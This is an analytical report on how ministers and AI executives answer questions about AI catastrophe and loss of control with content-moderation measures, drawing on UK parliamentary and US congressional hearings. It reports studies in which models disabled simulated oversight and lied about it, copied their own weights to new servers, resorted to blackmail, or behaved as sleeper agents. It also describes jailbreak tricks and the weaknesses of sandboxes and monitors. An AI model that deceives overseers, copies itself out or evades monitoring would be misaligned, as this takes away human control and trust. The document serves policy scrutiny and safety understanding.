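# How policy questions about AI catastrophe get answered with content moderation

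## What separates a question about catastrophe from an answer about content?

Lawmakers sometimes ask ministers and AI companies about catastrophe, such as whether an advanced system could escape human control or help somebody kill on a very large scale. The replies are sometimes about the rules and filters that determine what a chatbot may show its users. Hansard (2026), the official report of Parliament, records an exchange in the British House of Commons on 20 May 2026 that contains both. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, cited warnings from scientists and Nobel laureates that advanced AI could pose existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its future as a whole. He asked whether the minister agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough, and what the government would do to introduce enforceable standards.

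Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister for science and technology, replied that regulations already apply to AI at the point of use. He said the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make unregulated chatbots meet requirements on illegal content. He also said Britain was at the forefront of international thinking about policy through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

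The point about AISI is relevant to the question, although Mohamed had just named AISI's voluntary arrangements as the thing that fell short. The only new legal power on Narayan's list concerned chatbots. It may well be a good law, but it doesn't address the question, because people who fear extinction aren't worried that a chatbot might display something illegal.

A single exchange can't show how common this is. To count such replies, we first need some idea of what a proper answer would look like, which depends on how an AI catastrophe might happen and what the filters do.

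### Two routes to a catastrophe

Governments have distinguished between two kinds of danger from AI since at least 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the summit's distinction. The first danger is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, anything from committing fraud to building a weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and control is hard or impossible to regain. Either could end in catastrophe, though the laws on the subject set different thresholds for what counts as one.

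Loss of control takes more explaining than misuse because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks like what they want, rather than writing in a goal line by line, so a system may learn something slightly different. Hadshar gives the example of an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to get the most points by going round in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race.

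The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, gives a less dramatic example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This kind of mismatch is called misalignment.

The boat did no harm, but the worry is about the same mismatch in a system that can plan, write code, spend money and get round the people supervising it. Such a system might hide what it is doing or resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. There is some laboratory evidence for this. Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. One model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make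 up a trained model) to new servers. These settings were staged, and the instruction strongly hinted at such behaviour. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 cites a study with a milder set-up, in which models with harmless business goals at a hypothetical company resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch trouble in time. The Lords Library also describes a passive version of loss of control, in which people stop checking decisions that have become too fast or too opaque to follow. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named autonomous systems that evade human oversight as a potential future risk, but made clear that he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

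### What a filter acts on

Content moderation means the rules and systems a service uses to decide which material or requests to allow, block, label or report. Social media companies developed it for posts, and AI companies apply it in roughly four layers.

One layer is the usage policy, a document that lists what customers may not do with a company's models, such as planning an attack or running a scam. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but engineers use it to decide what to block, and it gives the company grounds to ban customers who break it.

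In training, people write sample answers for a model to imitate or rate the answers it gives, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. If the raters prefer a refusal whenever a user asks for bomb instructions, the model learns to refuse. Developers also attack their own models with trick prompts and train them on the ones that worked. Attacks still succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. People have got past refusals by writing the request in Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding others.

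A classifier is a separate program that scores text and blocks whatever scores above a set threshold. It can check the request before the model receives it and the output before the user does. The safety report rates such filters as very effective against misuse and accidental harm, though they require extra computing power and leave some gaps.

The last layer is account enforcement. The company watches how customers use the model and cuts off those who break the policy. Some misuse is hard to spot this way, and honest safety researchers can be cut off by mistake. Enforcement also depends on the company running the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can train the refusals out of it, and the company has no account to close.

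The law can add further duties. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires chatbot services within its scope to protect all users from illegal content, and children from content unsuitable for their age, as Narayan explained in a written answer of October 2025. The answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record.

Every measure described so far acts on a user's request or the model's response. In a hypothetical case where no user wants anything bad, a firm assigns an AI agent to cut the firm's computing bill. Engineers keep pausing the agent, which slows its progress, so it rents space on an outside server and copies itself there.

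The customer asked to save money, which broke no rule in the usage policy and gave the model nothing to refuse. A classifier on the input would find nothing wrong with the request, and one on the output would find commands that look like ordinary system administration, unless someone designed it to look for self-copying. Closing the customer's account helps by stopping whatever is still running on the developer's machines, but it doesn't stop the copy.

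Other measures do bear on the case, because they target the model's own behaviour, whoever the user is. Developers can confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment with little or no access to the outside world. They can withhold permission to open accounts or spend money, monitor the agent's written reasoning for signs of deception, or require a human to approve risky steps. AISI has one team that designs and tests such controls and another that funds research on alignment, which means getting systems to behave as people intend. None of these methods is reliable yet. A sandboxed agent is less useful, human approvers tend to trust the machine too much, and training a model to write reasoning without signs of deception can teach it to mislead.

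### Where the two overlap

A filter that blocks help with a biological weapon is a real answer to catastrophic misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have added extra safeguards to new models since January 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. A senator who asks what stops a terrorist from using a model should hear about classifiers, but the same reply doesn't explain what stops the model itself from causing a catastrophe.

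Content moderation and catastrophe prevention also overlap. If a person deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control, a trained refusal might help. Developers can remove dangerous virology from the training data, and a model that never learned it cannot easily use it, whether a user asks for it or not. And a classifier that scans outputs for bomb recipes is similar, as software, to a monitor that scans an agent's actions for sabotage, and differs mainly in what developers built it to detect.

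Questioners also confuse the two. Straight after Mohamed in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her complaint was about content, but AISI focuses on serious security risks. People use the word "safety" for both, which adds to the confusion.

### What officials mean by loss of control

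Official bodies disagree about what "loss of control" means, including whether the loss has to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared several definitions and found no agreed one. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, similarly refers to "no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A RAND report on emergency preparedness emphasises oversight, describing loss of control as humans failing to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

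A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest wording. It covers, among other things, a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that includes a lot of ordinary software with bugs.

The disagreement has started to matter in practice. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee dated 4 September, noted that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July. That counts as loss of control under the senators' wording, but under the safety report's wording it counts only if regaining control of the agents proved extremely costly or impossible.

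Stix and colleagues would grade such cases. A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, for example human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also has a scale, which runs up to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large. Grading seems sensible, if only because a minister and a questioner who both say "loss of control" may mean very different events.

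The European Commission's press statement on the EU's rules lists lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model as separate systemic risks. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* quotes the statement.

The British position is less clear. In February 2026 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that many experts take the possibility seriously, that AISI is researching it, and that the Alignment Project, a funding consortium, has up to £27 million to distribute, but he gave no definition. Eight days earlier Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, had said in another written answer on Parallel Parliament that the department's AI risk register includes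 loss-of-control scenarios, so officials presumably have some working idea of what belongs there.

### A test, and five kinds of reply

A reader can sort most replies to questions about loss of control by asking whether the proposed measure would still work against the harm in question if no user had bad intent. Sandboxes and limits on an agent's permissions pass this test, while usage policies, misuse filters and account closures mostly fail it. The test has to specify the harm because a filter that keeps frightening material from a child also works without anyone's bad intent, yet has nothing to do with a model that evades its overseers. A measure that passes may still be inadequate, since a sandbox can leak.

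Substitution is answering a question about one risk with a measure that addresses another, without saying so. An executive who admits to having no plan for loss of control, and then describes what the company does about misuse, is not substituting, because the change of subject is open.

Suppose a legislator asks the head of an AI company what the company would do if one of its models copied itself to an outside server without being told to. The reply could take five forms.

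| Class of reply | What the executive might tell the legislator | Would it help with the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The company monitors its agents for self-copying and has rehearsed a shutdown with cloud providers, but is not sure the shutdown would work | Perhaps |
| Misuse only | Classifiers block users who want help with weapons or hacking | No, since no user asked for help with either |
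| Content only | The company removes illegal material and offers parental controls | No |
| Another subject | AI will create jobs, and the country must stay ahead of China | No |
| No answer | The company takes safety very seriously and looks forward to working with the legislator | There is nothing to assess |

A reply can be direct without being good. An executive who argues that self-copying cannot happen has replied directly, and so has one who admits that nobody at the company has thought about it. The two kinds of substituted safety measure also differ in how far they stray from the question. A misuse-only reply is closer because it concerns something that could kill a great many people, and it would count as direct if the legislator had asked about weapons.

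Sorting replies this way has weaknesses, some of them serious. Well-known exchanges are not a representative sample, because people share clips of witnesses fumbling but rarely share competent written answers about sandboxing. A collection of these exchanges can therefore show that substitution happens, but not how often.

One reply can also fall into several classes, as Narayan's did in May 2026, and a speaker's replies can change class within minutes. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords session from January 2026 on superintelligence, AI that would exceed the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A peer asked how the government could claim to take it seriously without having published even a consultation. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, cited data protection guidance, a scheme for medical devices and the Online Safety Act. Shortly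 afterwards, when another peer asked about economic risks, she brought up AISI's work on capabilities that would test the limits of human control, so quoting either reply alone would misrepresent her position.

A reply about content counts as substitution only where the question was plainly about something else. In January 2026 an MP asked what the science department was doing to help ensure that AI companies embed "safety-by-design principles" in generative AI products. Narayan began his reply, published on Parallel Parliament, with the Online Safety Act. The question was vague and did not rule out that answer, so it is hardly fair to blame him for giving it.

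Repeated wording also distorts a count. On the day the MP asked for a definition of loss of control, the department also received a question about how government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Narayan answered both on 5 March, and his reply on coordination, also on Parallel Parliament, opens with the same two sentences as the one on the definition. Treating the replies as two independent pieces of evidence would count the same drafting twice.

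## What were US senators told when they asked about extreme risk?

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. According to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman was also asked about the end of humanity. He did not answer the question on his first attempt and barely answered it on his second.

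In his opening statement, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment, fraud and deepfakes, and said that his own biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of millions of jobs. Later, when questioning Altman, he quoted an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Before Altman could explain the line, Blumenthal said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

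The quoted line is hard to read as a remark about employment, but Blumenthal had now asked two questions, and Altman answered the easier one. He said that the effect on jobs was difficult to predict, that GPT-4 (OpenAI's newest model at the time) was a tool and not a creature, and that the jobs of the future would be better. This reply addressed jobs directly, but it belongs in the "another subject" class as an answer to the question about his nightmare. Blumenthal had raised the subject of jobs himself.

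Blumenthal put the same questions to the other two witnesses. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also talked about jobs and described IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, discussed jobs too, but said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and it was germane to find out.

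Blumenthal asked whether Altman wanted to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". His reply falls in the "no answer" class because he named no way the harm might happen and no measure against it, though he sounded candid and Marcus later vouched for his sincerity. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to the next senator, and nobody asked what he meant by "quite wrong".

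Although the question was clearly dodged, this exchange is a poor example of content moderation replacing an answer. Altman mentioned no filter or policy, and the senator had changed the subject before he did.

### Questions about content, and one about killing everybody

Altman brought up refusals, policies and monitoring that day, but in reply to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a polling place, and the tweet it wrote sent voters to a made-up address. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked which requests to GPT-4 count as harmful, he listed violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and adult content. Both senators had asked about content, so his replies answered their questions.

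Hirono then asked what kind of licensing scheme could protect the country "from harmful content". Altman said that today's models didn't need a licensing agency, but that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. He openly changed the subject from content to far more powerful AI, which is the reverse of the pattern this report is looking for.

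John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could, intentionally or not, use AI to "kill all of us". He asked each of them for two or three reforms in plain English.

Montgomery offered transparency, meaning disclosure of a model's training data and performance. When Kennedy pressed her on which rules she meant, she added impact assessments and a list of the highest-risk uses, some of which the EU planned to ban. A ban on certain uses might cover a deliberate attack, but otherwise it is difficult to see how any of this would help if a system were about to kill everybody. Most of her reply was about another subject. Her answer followed from IBM's position that AI is "just a tool" and that the law should regulate its uses.

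Marcus asked for a safety review before any release to about 100 million people, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and funding for research on short-term and long-term safety. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and get out onto other people's computers.

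Altman replied directly. The test he described concerns the model's own behaviour, and it would matter even if every user meant well. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money.

Some other direct answers were shorter. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said "we shouldn't allow that", and answered "Sure" when Graham asked whether it could be done. Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus among others, calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that he preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. He also said OpenAI had seen no sign that training its next model would itself be dangerous, though that might change.

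Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said, "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but he also asked for time on the more capable systems to come. Blumenthal replied that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

### What Altman put in writing

Senators got another chance to ask through questions for the record, which members of Congress send to witnesses in writing after a hearing. On 22 June, Altman (2023) answered ten questions from four senators in *Questions for the Record*. None of the ten mentioned extinction, superhuman AI or loss of control. Four were about the rights of creators, including the only one from Blumenthal, who asked how AI companies should acknowledge and pay the artists, journalists and scientists whose work trains their models. That was a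 reasonable question, but he had quoted the line about humanity's existence five weeks earlier and got no explanation of it, and he didn't ask for one now.

Kennedy's questions came closest to extreme risk. He asked for a list of OpenAI's evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and for "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before release. Altman answered the first request by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks and how staff had tested for them, with page numbers. He did not supply the list of required tests, but described a process in which a safety board reviews models likely to have much greater or newer abilities, while small changes to existing models go through fewer checks.

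He wrote that OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a given risk category or performing about equally well across different types of input. At other times, staff make a broader judgement, such as whether their understanding of the risks has "converged" to a stable point.

A refusal rate can't show whether an agent would copy itself to an outside server without being asked. Altman had suggested a test for this to Kennedy in May, but the text of his letter doesn't mention it.

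Even so, calling this reply a substitution would be harsh. Kennedy's written question was about tests in general and didn't mention the "berserk wing", and dangerous-capability evaluations and a review board can both be relevant to loss of control. The problem is that Kennedy asked what a model has to pass, and the letter didn't identify any test that every model has to pass.

Durbin asked what matters most in a liability law for AI. Altman wrote in reply that AI services, the companies that build on them, and users should each answer for the choices they control. He noted that OpenAI's usage policies forbid uses that may cause "individual or societal harm". He thought a liability law should consider whether a developer had made its rules clear and built reasonable safeguards, and whether a user had ignored them. It should also recognise that AI systems "respond to human-driven commands".

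This works for a scammer who gets around a filter, but much less well for an agent that does damage nobody asked for. Durbin hadn't raised that case, though. His question grew out of a discussion of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and he got an answer in the same terms.

Durbin also asked how to protect children's mental health. Altman's answer included age limits, trained refusals, human review, and reports to the authorities about images of child abuse. These are all content moderation measures, and they were relevant to Durbin's question.

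In the same letter, Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He compared this to the licensing of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release. The passage appears word for word in the replies to both Kennedy and Durbin, so it should count as one statement. None of the senators' written questions was about extinction, so the letter did not evade that question, though anyone who searches it for "usage policies" or "refuse" will find both and could easily think it did.

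### July 2023: the chairman asks again

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July. The transcript is in a separate volume with the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Blumenthal opened with the public's fear of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He mentioned human extinction and an AI that in effect resists being switched off, and said these fears needed addressing.

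Russell told the senators that most of his work over the past decade had been on how people could keep power forever over "entities more powerful than ourselves". He asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Bengio distinguished harm by malicious people from harm by systems whose strategies conflict with human values. He wanted governments to look at who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how intellectually powerful it is, and how much it can do in the world.

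Amodei grouped the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, misuse of more capable systems would come next, and systems that might threaten humanity through their own autonomy would come later. He said he would concentrate on misuse. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Models at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two or three years. Amodei had shifted from autonomy to misuse, but he said so and explained that the danger of misuse was both near and severe.

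Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, and the witnesses discussed deepfakes, labels and propaganda. Amodei explained that Anthropic trains its model on a written set of principles, which include an instruction not to generate misinformation, and that the company's business terms include the same rule. A clip that cut from Blumenthal's opening statement to this reply would make Amodei appear to answer a worry about extinction by citing his company's terms of use. The full transcript shows that Blumenthal had moved on to elections and Amodei was answering that question.

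Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Klobuchar about election fakes and phone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians. In the second round, however, Blumenthal returned to superhuman AI. He described a system that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply, and got three direct answers when he asked whether countermeasures were within human reach.

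Amodei thought that truly autonomous models might arrive not much later than the biological risks. He said it was essential to be able to measure the danger, because otherwise any regulator would be a rubber stamp, and he worried about whether this could happen in time. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He called this his own calculation but did not show it, so the figure is best taken as a strong opinion. He expected some risk to remain, particularly from people who ignore rules, and wanted non-profit laboratories to research defences. He wanted these laboratories spread across several allied countries, in case a government with power over a superhuman AI stopped being democratic.

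Russell wanted mathematical guarantees of safety. He said nuclear plant designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million years. He considered AI to be in its infancy by comparison. He also doubted that any government could match the money going into AGI companies, which he put at $10 billion a month. So he proposed forcing companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could show it would never do so again. This would give them a commercial reason to understand what they had built. He also suggested redesigning computers so that they run only code they can prove to be safe.

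All of these measures would apply even if nobody meant any harm. Blumenthal's questions also partly addressed whether they would be enough. He noted that Anthropic had tested its model Claude 2 for self-replication, and asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down. Amodei agreed. He expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a model would pass its tests and later prove unsafe, and the company would then need a way to recall or change it.

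A recall works only while the developer controls the model, and Amodei later observed that companies give up that control when they release a model for anyone to download. They would presumably also lose control of a model that had copied itself to someone else's server, which is when being able to stop it would matter most.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. Amodei asked for a testing regime that would cover misinformation, then biological weapons, then autonomous replication, and he wanted controls in place by 2025 or 2026. His timing was good on biology, since several developers began adding extra safeguards against such misuse in 2025. Blumenthal left the record open for two weeks, but the published volume contains no written questions to the witnesses.

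People who already worried about extinction were pleased with the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the "substantive discussion of existential risks", and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk* called the amount of attention to the subject surprising. They were right that the hearing differed from the one in May, although they were looking for such passages, and elections, privacy and labour practices took up much of the afternoon. Blumenthal asked about autonomous AI without offering the witnesses a way to avoid the question, and the company executive answered about as directly as the two professors.

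### Loss of control at a hearing about China

Two years later, on 25 June 2025, the subject came up at a House hearing about how America could stay ahead of China. The chairman opened with chip smuggling and stolen technology, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's record of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, then gave a speech that moved from chatbots to rogue AI within a few minutes. He displayed a conversation in which a therapy chatbot encouraged a teenager who talked of getting rid of his parents, and he praised an Illinois bill to ban such products. Later he played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that has broken free of human control. He proposed a separate remedy for that danger, an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to align with human values and obey the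 laws that apply to people.

One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems. He urged Congress to set up a classified testing programme to measure loss-of-control and weaponisation risks, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

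Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking Beall whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an AI system, which could become an independent actor that the whole world had to deal with. In the same article, Representative Dusty Johnson says he suspects the testimony has "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, was there as well. The two main points of his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), were that America could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right. Representative Neal Dunn asked him about research in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario, and about research on "sleeper agents", AI systems that could act normally for months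 before changing their behaviour. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, Clark replied that safety testing might mitigate the risks, and Dunn told him "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

Clark answered the question directly, since a test can examine what a model does on its own initiative. Dunn still had good reason to be dissatisfied. A sleeper agent is by definition a system that behaves well while people are watching, so a clean test result is least reassuring in the case he had asked about. The same commentary calls this the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but the Senate hearing of July 2023 has at least as good a claim to that description.

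A hearing's topic can also shift the discussion away from extreme risk before anyone asks a question. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a subcommittee on courts and intellectual property that AI companies planned to go beyond AGI and build superintelligence, which could upend the political system and the international order. The first implication the witness identified as "within the scope of this hearing" was that the government should protect those companies' trade secrets.

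Clark's written follow-up resembles Altman's from two years earlier. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) answered seven questions from two members, none about loss of control. Representative Seth Moulton asked which international norms should govern military AI. Clark called for human involvement in high-risk decisions and for government testing of advanced models. He also cited Anthropic's usage policy, which requires qualified professionals for some uses and forbids others. That policy is a company's rules for its customers, which makes it an odd choice for an international norm, but the rest of the reply addressed the question.

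Representative Haley Stevens asked how urgent the threat was from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seldom refused dangerous requests. Clark replied with a count of refusals, which was the right kind of evidence for a question about misuse. An updated version of R1 refused 4 of the 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that Anthropic asked it, while two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Stevens had written that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but by Clark's figures the two Claude models refused only about half of the questions.

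## How did British ministers, regulators and companies answer questions about superintelligence?

British parliamentarians asked about extreme risk more bluntly than most of their American counterparts had. The House of Lords discussed superintelligence, or AI that escapes human control, on four days between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Ministers addressed the question by citing AISI's work on all four days, but on three of them they also brought up online safety as a substitute for an answer, often in the same speech.

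### Four days in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate by asking what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited the MI5 chief's warning about systems that evade human oversight and asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to stop anyone developing it in Britain, and to champion an international ban. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban, for help with his speech. Other peers also thanked the group during these debates, and its involvement may be why so many of their questions were pointed.

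Lord Leong, replying for the government, said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and that its Alignment Project would give out up to £15 million for research on keeping such systems controllable. Up to this point, he had answered the question directly. He then said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid AI progress, which could transform society and national security, and added, "We are not complacent."

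As evidence for this, he said the Technology Secretary was looking at what more could be done about chatbots and had urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make sure that any chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act were safe for children. He told peers that Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

Most of Leong's speech was direct, but this part was substitution, because he used protecting children from chatbots to support a claim about readiness for rapid AI progress. Protecting children is worth doing, but it doesn't show that anyone is ready for that progress. Leong had a reason to mention chatbots somewhere, because Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee had talked about AI teddy bears and about young people who took their own lives after becoming attached to AI systems.

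Leong didn't say yes or no to any of Fairfax's requests. He also didn't respond to Lord Goldsmith, who had asked whether data centres should be required to have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear plants are. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether regulating only the users of AI gave its developers a "free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

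In the 26 January exchange described earlier, a peer doubted that the government took superintelligence seriously, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited the Online Safety Act, among other things. Her reply looks slightly more relevant in the fuller text on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes Hansard. The peer had complained in passing about "the harmful activities of stand-alone AI bots", which gave her a reason to mention online safety. He was almost certainly Clement-Jones, because the questioner was a Liberal Democrat who declared an interest as a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper, as Clement-Jones did in later debates.

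The reply was weak even as an answer about bots. A month later Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee that the Act didn't cover chatbots that neither connect users to one another nor search the web, and the stand-alone bots in the question may well have been of that kind.

In her first answer that day, Lloyd had come closer to the subject, saying AISI was helping the government identify emerging risks, including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, objected that nothing prevented companies from developing it. Lloyd replied that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks, but companies don't need approval to build the model itself.

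That is a reasonable way to handle a biased hiring program, but it does little about a system that escapes control while its developer is still testing it, because no hospital or bank is using it yet. Clement-Jones made a related objection three days later, arguing that once a system is more intelligent than its regulator, people will already have lost the ability to control its use.

On 29 January Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. In the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister heard several arguments for and against the idea. Hunt said that countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally turbulent times. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but out of reach while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable, and wanted a consultation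 on regulating general-purpose AI that would consider giving AISI legal powers. Lord Markham, a Conservative, pointed out that a superintelligence project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. He said that if only the West stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop superintelligence first.

Lloyd took no clear position on a moratorium in her reply and never used the word. She did say that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI "will keep us safest of all", which suggests that she opposes one.

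Lloyd did talk about Ofcom, which she said had hired online safety experts from technology platforms, law enforcement, universities and elsewhere. She was answering Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who had brought up Ofcom and doubted that it could carry out its present duties, let alone take on superintelligence. Without that context, her remark would look like an absurd reply to a question about a moratorium. Even so, she dealt only with the easier half of his doubt, since experience with social media doesn't obviously prepare anyone to supervise a system cleverer than they are.

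Later in the same speech she said that AISI was tracking capabilities that would help AI to "evade human control" and shared evidence of the most serious risks with the Home Office and other security bodies. She also cited the £15 million for alignment research. These points directly addressed most speakers' worries, though they did not directly answer the question on the order paper.

The last of the four sessions, on 3 February, included both the most specific reply and the least relevant one. Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence, and Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Tarassenko asked for an expert commission, Leong said that AISI tested models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". This answer was direct, but he didn't say what happens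 when a model crosses one of those lines.

Viscount Colville of Culross then asked whether Britain might copy a Californian rule requiring developers to publish a catastrophic-risk assessment before releasing a model. Leong said the government was already doing a lot. It was setting up a Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British companies, would give some 10 million people AI skills by 2030, and would support small businesses. This answer was the worst mismatch of the four days, but it belongs in the "another subject" class because it concerned neither catastrophic-risk assessments nor content moderation.

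### The same sentences again

Some of these replies are similar, evidently because ministers were drawing on the same text. On 8 January Leong said that nobody could be sure how AI would "develop and impact society" over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and he called for "evidence-based foresight", technical solutions and global co-ordination. Lloyd used nearly the same words on 29 January, but omitted "perhaps even less than that", which Leong had added after "five".

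Lloyd said the "point of use" sentence on 26 January. Narayan reused it on 23 February, with one extra word, to open a written answer on whether Britain's AI regulation was adequate (the text is on Parallel Parliament). Leong had made the same point in looser language on 8 January.

The three ministers' answers should therefore be treated as closer to one source than to three. Their evasions were stock lines, and so were their direct answers about AISI's 30 tests and the alignment funding.

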